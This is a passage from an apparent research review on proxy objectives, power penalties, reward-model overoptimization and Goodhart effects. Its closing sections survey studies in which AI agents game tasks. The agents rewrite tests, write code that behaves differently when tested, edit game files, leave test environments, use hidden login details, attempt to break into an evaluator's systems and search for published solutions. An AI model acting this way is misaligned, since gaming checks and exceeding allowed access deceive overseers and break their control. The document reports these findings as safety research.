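An agent usually can't bring about every outcome its designers might specify, because the weather, the requests and the sensor readings are not all under its control. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knew the environment could bring it about. Suppose each outcome is attainable in only one environment out of 100. The designers then need a list of safe outcomes, and the agent works down the list until it reaches one it can bring about. On average it has to go through 100 entries, so at 10 bits per entry the list takes about 1,000 bits.

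Theorem 1 has the same form. An objective that meets the safety threshold must satisfy

mutual information ≥ (1/p) × D

where

D = t × log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) × log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))

Here t is the safety threshold, and p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, averaged over environments. The baseline term b is the average true reward from optimizing an uninformed objective, plus half its standard deviation. The theorem's two main assumptions are that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that knowing what is attainable reveals nothing about what people prefer.

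The proof ranks all outcomes by their proxy reward. No outcome is attainable with an average probability above p, so at best the agent ends up among the top 1/p outcomes. To meet the threshold, those outcomes must have an average true reward of at least t. Outcomes picked without information would average at most b, and raising the expected reward of one outcome from b to t takes at least D bits. Because the rewards are independent, information about one outcome doesn't help with the others, so the designers need D bits for each of about 1/p outcomes.

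With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01, D is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505), or about 2.33 bits. The total then depends on p:

| Average attainability of the most attainable outcome | Minimum information |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,330 bits |
| 1 in a million | 2.33 million bits (about 290 kilobytes) |
| 1 in a trillion | 2.33 trillion bits (about 290 gigabytes) |

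Designers would need at least this many bits to encode the information in a fixed-length message. In the third row, letting the length vary would reduce this number by at most about 23 bits on average.

This is a stronger kind of result than the proof by Cross and colleagues that disastrous proxies exist. Under the assumptions of Theorem 1, every objective with too little information falls below the threshold on average, however cleverly the designers use the bits. The bound is only a minimum, so an objective with enough information can still be unsafe.

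### How large the numbers really are

The third row is less alarming than it looks. A typical phone photo is larger than 290 kilobytes, and developers train AI models on vastly more text than that, although only text about people's preferences would count. For the coding agent, the researchers estimate that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designers might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

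The terabyte-scale figure is hard to justify. D depends on how rare good outcomes are, not on the length of a full description of one, and it grows very slowly as b shrinks. At a threshold of 0.5, D would be only about 165 bits even if b were 10^−100. For D to reach a terabyte, b would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Unless good outcomes are that rare, nearly all of a very large bound must come from low attainability.

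The size of b is also open to dispute. A value of 0.01 means that a capable agent with an arbitrary goal would destroy almost everything people value. If such an agent mostly left people alone, b might be 0.4, and the bound in the third row would fall from 2.33 million bits to about 29,000. Thorstad doubts that AI systems will seek power on a catastrophic scale. Anyone who shares that doubt has reason to doubt the large numbers, even if they accept the proof.

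In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call their earlier approach, which defined catastrophe by what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, problematic because it relies on facts about the environment that aren't obvious. Their new definition compares the agent's performance with the value of the world if nobody deploys the agent and the value of a very simple sequence of states that has nothing to do with people's preferences. In the computer game Minecraft, for example, a random arrangement of blocks would almost certainly not contain the city a player had spent years building, and would be very unlikely to contain anything the player especially hated. An agent's performance is half-catastrophic if it loses half the difference between the two values.

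This makes it easier to see why a catastrophe would be bad, but it doesn't establish that a capable agent with the wrong objective would cause one. The size of the bound in Theorem 1 still depends on whether it would.

### Which power penalties the theorem covers

If a power penalty scores outcomes, it is part of the proxy reward. A designer might calculate the penalty from the assets that the shop agent owns at the end of the year. If the theorem's assumptions hold, it then applies to R − λM, so the task score R, the weight λ and the power measure M must together contain enough information about people's preferences.

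Prohibiting bad outcomes one at a time adds very little information to an objective. If every outcome is worth either 0 or 1, a baseline term of 0.01 means that about one outcome in 2,700 is good. Naming a good outcome then conveys about 11 bits, while a patch that marks one more outcome as bad conveys about 0.0005 bits, because that outcome was almost certainly bad anyway. Designers would need more than four billion such patches to reach 2.33 million bits. The nearest unblocked strategy is therefore a serious problem for designers who can only prohibit individual outcomes, without generalizing from them.

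The theorem covers only objectives that the designers fix before the agent learns about its environment and that depend only on what happens. It doesn't cover AUP, whose penalty depends on what the agent could do, so the same outcome can incur different penalties in different environments. Heitzig and Potham's metric likewise depends on what people could have done.

With a large enough λ, an AUP agent does nothing, and so performs as well as the uninformed policy even though its objective contains no information about preferences. By contrast, an objective that scores only outcomes can reward inaction only by describing what inaction would lead to, which varies from one environment to another.

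Inaction does well with so little information because the world already reflects what people want. Marklund and colleagues give three reasons: people have already improved their surroundings, they will go on doing so, and evolution has fitted some of their preferences to the world, as with the need for oxygen. A penalty that compares the agent's effects with inaction can use all this without the designers writing any of it down. The designers still face the loopholes that Armstrong found, which concern how AUP measures power rather than how much information about preferences it contains.

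The same facts cast doubt on the theorem's second assumption. If people built a grid because they value electricity, an agent can attain outcomes with a working grid more easily than it otherwise could. The outcomes it can attain are then some evidence of what people prefer.

### What catastrophes have in common

The assumption of independent rewards is the more serious problem for applying Theorem 1 to power. Under that assumption, designers who learn that an agent seizing a power station would be bad learn nothing about whether its seizing a waterworks would be bad. A power penalty relies on the opposite view, that many catastrophes share a feature that designers can describe once. Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture, which attributes catastrophes to incentives to seek power, is a version of this view.

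The paper acknowledges that the assumption rules out generalizing from one outcome to another, and Theorem 2 is a first attempt to relax it. The theorem divides outcomes into groups, so that all outcomes in a group have the same true reward and rewards are independent across groups. The bound keeps its form, but p is now the average attainability of the most attainable group, where an agent attains a group if it brings about any outcome in it.

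If an agent can reliably attain some group, p is close to 1 and the bound is close to 2.33 bits. A low bound doesn't prove that a few bits are enough, but in simple cases they are. For example, if there are 1,000 groups and the agent can always attain any of them, the designers can name a safe group in about 10 bits, and an agent that pursues it will be safe.

The researchers doubt that grouping helps much in practice. They consider a world without chance, in which each outcome is either attainable or not. They argue that similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, an agent in a given environment can bring about either every outcome in a group or none of them. The group is then no more attainable than a single outcome, so the bound doesn't shrink.

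Whether that is right depends on whether the outcomes in a group are attainable in the same environments. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each attainable in one environment out of a million. If they are all attainable in the same environment, the group's attainability is one in a million and the bound is 2.33 million bits. If each is attainable independently of the others, there is a 63% chance that the agent can bring about at least one, and the bound is about 3.7 bits.

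The researchers' assumption is reasonable for groups of outcomes that differ only in small details, but it seems wrong for the groups that a power measure would use. One such group contains all the outcomes in which the grid's operators can still overrule the agent. Some of these outcomes include a heat wave and others a mild summer, so no environment allows all of them, but almost every environment allows some. The agent can usually reach an outcome in this group by doing nothing, since the operators start in charge.

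### Whether designers could describe the groups

Theorem 2 treats the grouping as known, so the bound leaves out the information needed to define the groups. For a power measure, that is most of the information required. Once an agent has an accurate concept of people remaining in control, the designers need only a few bits to tell it to keep them in control. The previous attempts to measure power failed because nobody had been able to write down that concept.

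Marklund and colleagues distinguish empirical uncertainty from specification uncertainty. Designers have empirical uncertainty if they don't know some fact about the world. They have specification uncertainty if they could write a correct program, given enough time, but haven't yet worked out which program it is. For example, the designers of a power penalty might recognize a takeover of the grid immediately and still not know which formula would detect every takeover. If power can be defined without reference to human values, as Turner hoped, finding the formula requires no information about preferences, though it could still be very hard.

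The groups would also have to be uniform, because Theorem 2 gives every outcome in a group the same value. Groups based on the AI's power would not be uniform, since they would put Krakovna's escaped virus with an uneventful day in the laboratory. A group based on human power would exclude the pandemic, but it might include outcomes in which the grid's operators keep full control but don't notice that the agent has loosened the safety thresholds.

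Even a few exceptions like this can ruin the objective, because the agent chooses the attainable outcome with the highest task score. Loose thresholds reduce the number of outages, so the unsafe outcomes may well score best.

Cross and colleagues offer some reassurance for cases where a broad group of outcomes is good. In one of their models, the world has a finite number of states with values from 0 to 1, and they ask how many states a proxy must misjudge before optimizing it is certain to lead to the worst state. If people consider no state perfect, one misjudged state is enough, as in the railroad switch example. If they consider 100,000 of a million states perfect, and the remaining states are not all equally bad, the proxy must misjudge at least 100,001. It must overrate the worst state and underrate every perfect one, since otherwise the agent might settle on a perfect state.

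But this guarantees only that disaster is not certain. A proxy that gives the top score to every perfect state and to one terrible state passes, even though an agent could still choose the terrible one.

A designer would therefore need a group of outcomes that the agent can reliably reach, that a program can recognize, and that contains no high-scoring disasters. Neither theorem rules this out. Theorem 1 shows that designers can't succeed by treating each outcome separately if attainability is very low. This supports measures based on shared features such as power, but it doesn't show that any existing measure uses the right features.

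### Objectives that designers can still change

Both theorems assume that the designers specify the objective once, before the agent learns about its environment. The researchers think it is better to keep updating the objective. Designers could give feedback as they watch the agent, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn about people's preferences from its surroundings.

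In the toy case, this would greatly reduce the information the designers had to supply. They needed a list of 100 safe outcomes because they didn't know which ones the agent could attain. An agent could instead find out what was attainable, describe its options, and ask which one people preferred. With eight options, the answer would take 3 bits. The designers would have to understand the options well enough to choose, and the agent would have to describe them honestly. An agent that already had an objective might prefer to influence the answer, which is one of the uncounted forms of power that the penalty was supposed to prevent.

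The researchers also mention limiting an agent's capability, which they prove can make even a poorly informed objective useful.

Finally, the theorems, like the loopholes in Turner's formula, apply directly only to an agent that searches for the highest score. Developers often train a system with rewards for a limited time, then release it with its parameters frozen. Such a system isn't explicitly optimizing any objective when people use it, though some researchers worry that it may behave as if it were. The three researchers behind the theorems leave it to future work to establish when a frozen system is safe.

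## Experiments on whether a better measure delays the failure

Mathematical results about proxies mostly describe perfect optimizers. Since 2022, researchers have also run experiments with limited optimizers, using measures whose quality they can vary. Nearly all of these experiments concern how well language models write rather than power. They are still the best evidence on how much a better measure helps, because the researchers could compare the measured score with a "true" one at every stage.

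### A gold standard and its proxies

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. The reward model is a proxy for human judgment, and checking it against people throughout training would take an enormous number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the people with a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of its comparisons, then optimized a language model against each proxy.

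They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and they keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training gradually changes the language model so that it writes higher-scoring answers. They measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, which describes how far the mix of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, so writing ten times as many answers adds only about 2.3.

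The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

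One of their prompts was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. A small proxy picked "A sponge" out of 10 answers, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it picked a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Single prompts don't follow the curve neatly. Out of 30,000 answers, the proxy picked one about potholes that the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge.

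### What larger proxies and more data changed

As the proxies got larger, β fell smoothly. To illustrate the effect on the best-of-n curve with invented numbers, suppose two proxies both have an α of 1, while β is 1/4 for the cruder one and 1/6 for the better one.

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score with the cruder proxy | Gold score with the better proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
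| 150 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |

Cutting β by a third moves the peak from about 150 answers to about 22,000, so a modest improvement in the measure allows far more search before the true score starts to fall. According to the formula, the better proxy still has a peak, as does every proxy unless β is zero. The last row is well beyond anything Gao and colleagues tested.

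More data also helped once the proxy had at least about 2,000 comparisons to train on, raising the gold score and reducing the later fall. With fewer, proxies of any size hardly did better than chance. Gao and colleagues also calculated, but didn't test, the benefit of collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the proxy during optimization. If the coefficients stay the same each time, splitting the optimization into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score.

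Gao and colleagues had expected a larger language model to exploit the proxy sooner. But models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is weak evidence against the idea that stronger systems always do more damage to a measure, because the researchers compared only two sizes and the larger model wrote better answers without searching any harder. They also thought that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy strategically, and warned that the trends might not hold for models that could.

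### Combining several proxies

Designers can combine several proxies instead of building one larger one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxies on the same data, varying only the random choices made in training. They tried three ways of combining the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The choice matters because a large error in one proxy can pull up the average. If four proxies give a bad answer 1 point and the fifth gives it 9, its average is 2.6, which beats a good answer that gets 2 from all five. If the lowest score is used instead, the good answer wins by 2 to 1.

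Coste and colleagues mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human judges. With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, taking the reward models' lowest score or penalizing their disagreement removed the fall in gold score, but averaging their scores did not. Final gold scores were up to about 75% higher than with a single proxy. In reinforcement learning, the same two methods reduced the fall, but removed it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. These gains added to those from larger proxies. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall under a single proxy and found that one reward model with three separate outputs did about as well as three complete reward models, with less computation.

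In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five models and trained five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed about answers that had been optimized against one of them, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. Ensembles therefore worked better when their members had been pretrained separately than when they shared a pretrained model. Neither kind of ensemble eliminated the problem, because all the members shared some errors. Assistants optimized for helpfulness still overused formulaic answers, and summarizers optimized for quality still wrote too much.

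Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) have since proved both parts of this in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. If the proxies' errors are unbiased, adding more proxies brings the result arbitrarily close to what the true reward would have produced, but the exploitation persists if the proxies share errors.

### Replications and a counter-result

The basic pattern has held up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn directly from preferences without training a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026), using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and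 recorded the highest gold score each reached with up to 8,192 answers.

That peak rose with the number of comparisons, M, but very slowly. It was close to a straight line when plotted against √(log M), which increases by only 40% between 600 and 300,000. For the smallest proxy, log M fit almost as well, but that is slow growth too. Aouad and colleagues also proved a limit for a simplified model in which the comparisons are the only information about true values:

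average gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of true values, K is the KL divergence and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise the limit without more data. Like Marklund and colleagues' first theorem, the proof assumes that the true values of different answers are independent. Real reward models generalize from one answer to another, but the experiments still found slow growth.

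*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) makes it harder to say what a better measure is. The study used language models as judges of short stories. Some judges reasoned in writing before choosing the better of two stories, and others just gave their choice. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories written by people. But story-writing models trained with the judges that didn't reason reached the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons.

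Similarly, a reasoning judge that agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time trained a better writer than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time. In another comparison, a trained reasoning judge raised its writer's gold Elo rating to 803, but the rating then fell to 501. A writer trained for equally long with a less accurate, off-the-shelf version of the same judge had a lower peak but finished higher, at 542.

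Larger judges still helped. The best judge for a 4-billion-parameter writer had 14 billion parameters and didn't reason. But larger writers seemed to run into the reasoning judges' weaknesses sooner. The gold rating peaked at about step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter writer and step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter writer. This fits the worry about strong optimizers better than Gao and colleagues' comparison did, though Raychev and colleagues didn't establish the cause.

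Part of the non-reasoning judges' advantage may be an artifact. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and the gold model was a non-reasoning model from the same family. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the writers trained by non-reasoning judges in 42, close to an even split. The experiment still shows that accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how well a measure will hold up under optimization.

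### Why rare, large errors matter

In regressional Goodhart, a plan's measured score is its true value plus an error, so a search for very high scores will mostly select for whichever of the two is more often extreme. Errors are thin-tailed if large ones are extremely rare, as in a bell curve, and heavy-tailed if their frequency falls more slowly than any exponential curve as errors get larger.

In the following invented example, true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The thin-tailed errors follow the same curve. One in 100 heavy-tailed errors is above 10, one in 10,000 is above 100 and one in a million is above 1,000. Errors are independent of true values. The table gives averages for the plan with the highest measured score.

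| Plans searched | Thin tails: measured score | Thin tails: true value | Heavy tails: measured score | Heavy tails: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 18 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 180 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1,800 | 0.003 |

When the measurement error has thin tails, half of the measured score is real, and more search keeps finding better plans. If the error has heavy tails, however, high scores are almost entirely error, and the highest-scoring plan out of a million is hardly better than one picked at random.

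*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. If errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, selecting for ever higher measured scores returns the average true value to what it would be without selection. If errors are independent and thin-tailed enough, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value rises without limit. The paper also shows that keeping a system close to its original behavior, a common safeguard, fails in the heavy-tailed case. The system can earn an enormous average score by very rarely producing an answer that scores far above its true value.

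Kwa and colleagues then examined two publicly available reward models, whose scores looked mostly thin-tailed. If the errors were also independent of true value, the gold score should not have fallen in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues favor the explanation that the errors are not independent, because answers with large errors also tend to be bad. They concede that the proxies Gao and colleagues used may instead have had heavier tails.

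Errors can mislead a search for high scores even if they average zero at every level of true value. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, plans with true values between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the measure is exact for all other plans. A measured score of 8 could come from a plan worth 8, which is eight standard deviations above average, or from a plan worth about 1 with an error of about 7, which is only three and a half standard deviations. The second is far more likely, so a search for very high scores will end up with a plan worth no more than 1, even though neither the true values nor the errors have heavy tails.

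Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and distinguish four outcomes of extreme optimization:

- No Goodhart effect: the proxy stays informative and the true goal reaches its maximum.
- Benign: the proxy stops being informative, but the goal still reaches its maximum.
- Weak: the goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
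- Strong: the goal falls to its minimum.

The thin-tailed columns in the table illustrate the benign case, and the heavy-tailed columns illustrate the weak case. For the strong case, Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which heavy-tailed errors tend to be largest for the plans with the lowest true value. When the required measured score is m, the average true value is roughly 1/m^(b−1), where a higher b means large errors are rarer. At m = 10, the average is 0.01 if b is 3 and 0.001 if b is 4. Rarer large errors make the outcome worse here because a large error then indicates an even lower true value.

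In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that the strong case is plausibly the default for powerful general-purpose systems and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The second claim is too strong for reward models, since Gao and colleagues predicted the gold score far beyond their original data. But they needed a gold model to check against to do this.

### Which lessons apply to power

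None of these experiments concerned power. To see what they imply for a power penalty, let U be the agent's uncounted power, meaning its actual power minus M. The objective that the designers intended is then

R − λ × (actual power) = (R − λM) − λU

The error in the written objective, λU, can't be independent of what the designers want, because they want less uncounted power (U). If each extra point on the written objective brings more than 1/λ units of uncounted power, the intended score goes down, even if the error has no heavy tail. In the shop example at λ = 1, switching from honest shopkeeping to persuasion added 2 points to the written score and 5 units of uncounted power, so the intended score fell by 3.

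Tails still affect how bad the result can get. If a few plans give the agent far more power than the rest, the result depends on whether M detects them.

The finding about ensembles supports penalizing an agent according to the highest of several estimates of its power, much as the output floor does for bank risk. But five estimates based on a company's accounts would all miss power gained through persuasion. Raychev and colleagues' result also suggests that designers should test a power measure by letting an agent optimize against it, not only by checking it on a fixed list of examples.

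Larger reward models delayed the failure, but it is less certain that a larger or better-trained power measure would. Gao and colleagues' proxies learned from a gold model that, by definition, accounted for everything relevant. A power measure would have to learn from people's judgments, and if those people overlooked a channel, a larger model would learn to overlook it too. The language models also couldn't influence the labels used to train the proxies, whereas German banks supplied the inputs to their own risk models. And without a gold standard for power, designers might not notice that actual power had started to rise while measured power stayed low.

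### Scoring power in text games

Some researchers have tried to measure the power of AI agents directly. An early example is MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark in which agents play text adventure games by choosing among written options. The games are annotated for several kinds of power and for ethical violations. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), which tests agents on the benchmark, describes four components of the power score: physical energy in watts, money, effects on others' well-being, and effects on social status. The score is the sum of all four over a whole game, averaged over several games.

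This measure counts more channels than one based on money alone, including some influence over people. But it can count only what the annotations cover, and adding the components together hides which kind of power the agent has. Averaging can also hide rare events. If an agent gains 1 unit in each of 99 games and 50 units in the hundredth, its average is about 1.5.

The benchmark paper reports some tension between winning points and behaving ethically, but also that agents could be steered toward less harmful choices while remaining competent. That is encouraging, but the games are far from a rich domain, since they offer a fixed list of options that someone has already annotated.

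### Estimating an agent's empowerment

A more general approach doesn't need anyone to label kinds of power. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, adapt empowerment, which Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing, to agents that read and write text. Their version, effective empowerment, depends on the actions an agent actually tends to take and not on all those it could take. It is the average of

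log [P(future state | present state, action) / P(future state | present state)]

Suppose an agent at a login page is equally likely to type the right password or a wrong one. The right one leads to the control panel and the wrong one to an error message. What the agent types determines which page comes next, so its effective empowerment at that point is 1 bit.

In realistic settings, nobody can list all the states, and many texts can describe the same one. Song and colleagues' method, EELMA, therefore uses a language model to turn each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers. It then trains neural networks to distinguish real future observations from ones taken from other runs, once with the agent's action as an input and once without. The estimate is the difference between the two scores. In small gridworlds and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle,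 where the true value can be calculated, its rank correlation with the estimate was 0.80 to 0.94.

Song and colleagues mainly tested whether empowerment tracks how well agents perform. In three of four areas of a web-browsing benchmark, its rank correlation with performance was 0.83 to 0.94, although they compared only four models. In the fourth area, online shopping, the two were unrelated, perhaps because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on reaching the right pages. With all the web results pooled, the correlation was 0.39.

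In a customer-service test on airline bookings, larger models had higher empowerment and better results. In the retail version, where every model failed more than 90% of the time, the smaller models had higher empowerment. They kept inventing invalid commands, which produced varied error messages.

A model called Qwen had high empowerment on Reddit tasks but did them badly, because in 40% of its runs it left the test environment and browsed real websites. This mismatch is a flaw in a measure of performance, but it might be an advantage in a measure of power, since designers of a power penalty would want to know about such behavior. The method also responded when an agent gained access it hadn't been given. Song and colleagues hid the login details for a shop's administration panel on another page, and one agent found and used them in 137 of 182 runs. Although nothing in the method specified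 that logging in was important, the average estimate was 0.27 bits when an agent typed valid details and −0.09 when it typed invalid ones. (The true quantity can't be negative, but the approximation can.)

Song and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment does not capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs, decisions and actions. The shop agent's persuasion of its rival is that kind of influence. The estimate could also miss a helper that the agent set up and then left alone, if most of the helper's effects came after the period that the estimate covers.

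They used the estimate only to evaluate agents, so no agent had a reason to keep it low. If agents were penalized for a high estimate, an agent could lower it just by being predictable. An agent that always types the right password at the login page gets into the control panel every time, yet its effective empowerment there drops from 1 bit to zero, because knowing what it typed adds nothing to what the present state already reveals.

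## How hard current AI agents search for routes around a restriction

The Goodhart argument assumes a strong optimizer, one that can find unintended ways of scoring well and will use them. Most of the evidence on whether today's AI agents do both comes from programming tasks, where an automatic test produces the score and the restriction is a written instruction.

### Tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating

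*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took programming tasks from two established benchmarks and changed the tests so that they contradicted the written description. If the description called for a result of 4, the altered test might require 5. Each agent was told to follow the description, to stop and report any faulty test, and not to modify the tests. An agent could therefore pass only by breaking its instructions.

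OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks from large software projects when a test's expected result had been altered, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one altered result, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents rewrote the tests, while others instead wrote code that behaved differently when tested.

How often agents cheated depended heavily on their instructions. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose wording and 1% under the strictest. On the large projects, letting agents hand a faulty task back to a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, even though an agent trying only to pass the tests would have had no reason to use this option. It reduced the rate much less for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

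AI models also get around the rules in games, and how often they do so depends on the prompt. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Bondarenko and colleagues in which models replaced a chess engine with a dummy program. In a smaller game, Malmqvist's *Winning at All Cost* (2025) let models make a move, quit or edit the game's files. Averaged over several prompts, OpenAI's o3-mini edited the files in 37.1% of its actions, DeepSeek's r1 in 27.5% and OpenAI's o1 in 17.5%. All three models made only legitimate moves under the "blank" prompt, while o3-mini edited files 80% of the time under the "creative" prompt.

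*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that every model the institute tested for cheating attempted it. The tasks involved breaking into simulated computer systems within set limits. A configuration error had made one task impossible, and the model working on it tried to get into the institute's own evaluation systems by running code on an outside service. The attempt failed, but it looks much more like a determined search than the tricks in the coding tests do.

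The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026). Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Terra and Sol, did routine office tasks 840 times and never used a forbidden tool. In 30 of those runs, the agent learned while the item was still unfinished that using the tool would count, and it set the item aside every time. Thirty runs without a violation are still compatible with a violation rate of almost 10%. AISI also reports that cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol significantly affected an evaluation by METR, another testing organization, so the model's compliance evidently varies between settings.

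### Whether more capable models cheat more

Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more, although Anthropic's newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. AISI found no clear trend with capability and concluded that a developer's training methods matter a lot.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a customer service agent could send its feedback link only to customers who seemed pleased. xAI's Grok 4 gamed the tasks most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least. They class all three as frontier models, so capability alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Even a low rate can matter for an agent that people use all day. An agent that cheats in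 1% of runs, for example, has a 63% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent runs.

A low rate also doesn't mean a model couldn't cheat. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models that learned to cheat on coding tests. They then showed the small models' code to other models and counted how often the other models cheated the same way on new tasks. After ten examples from one of the small models, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the cheat in 85% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Several much weaker models also stayed near zero. The researchers point out that copying a cheat takes both ability and willingness. GPT-5.5 probably had the ability, so its low rate suggests it was unwilling.

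Comparing the same model before and after training gives a clearer result. In four such comparisons, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect than its training on how often it gamed the task. All six models tested gamed it more often overall at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model gamed it less often at high effort in at least one setting. According to the Goodhart argument, the shortfall should grow as an agent searches more plans.

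*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes the less hopeful view that such behavior is a structural consequence of optimizing proxies with capable models rather than a result of particular training choices. The large differences between models fit AISI's view better. Both could be right if training on imperfect scores tends to produce cheating and some developers have learned to train much of it away.

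All these figures depend on detection. The AI monitors that Zhong and colleagues used caught 86% to 89% of cheating cases on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the large projects.

### What agents do when one route is closed

The nearest unblocked strategy argument predicts that an agent will move to a similar plan when designers block the one it prefers. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this in *Shortcutting the Fix*. They gave three models tasks based on real changes to public software projects. An agent could write its own solution or look for the published one, and the ordinary instructions neither allowed nor forbade looking. The same three models then judged every run by majority vote. The table shows the results for one of the agents, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on 300 tasks with three runs each.

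| Route to the published solution | Tried, with internet | Tried, without | Worked, with internet | Worked, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original project online | 67.8% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 0% |
| Version history on the computer | 19.8% | 38.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Memory of the published code | 32.8% | 57.2% | 20.7% | 33.9% |
| Anything else | 33.9% | 54.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With the internet cut off, the agent tried the other routes much more often, and the share of runs with at least one attempt stayed at about 90%. But closing the best route still cut the share of runs in which the agent completed the task with the help of a shortcut from 72% to 26%. The 26% figure is uncertain, because two of the researchers checked 100 of the runs without internet by hand and agreed with the AI judges about whether a shortcut had worked in only 70.

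Gui (2026) closed the routes more thoroughly in *Coding or Cheating?*. Nine models worked on 20 tasks from three large projects, with no network access and no later version of the code on the machine. Most models looked for the answer anyway. Typically, they made an honest attempt first, and when it stalled they looked for later versions of the project, then for leftover data in its storage, and finally searched the rest of the computer. In one run, a DeepSeek model reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark, tried one route after another, and settled on its own solution when they all failed. Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception, and its only flagged actions were ones Gui considers ordinary engineering.

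Attempts were more common on harder tasks, whereas Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the altered versions of easy ones. The effort required may explain both patterns. Gui's tasks had an honest solution, and looking for the answer became more attractive when that solution was hard to find. The altered tests could not be passed honestly, and a complicated task made even cheating laborious.

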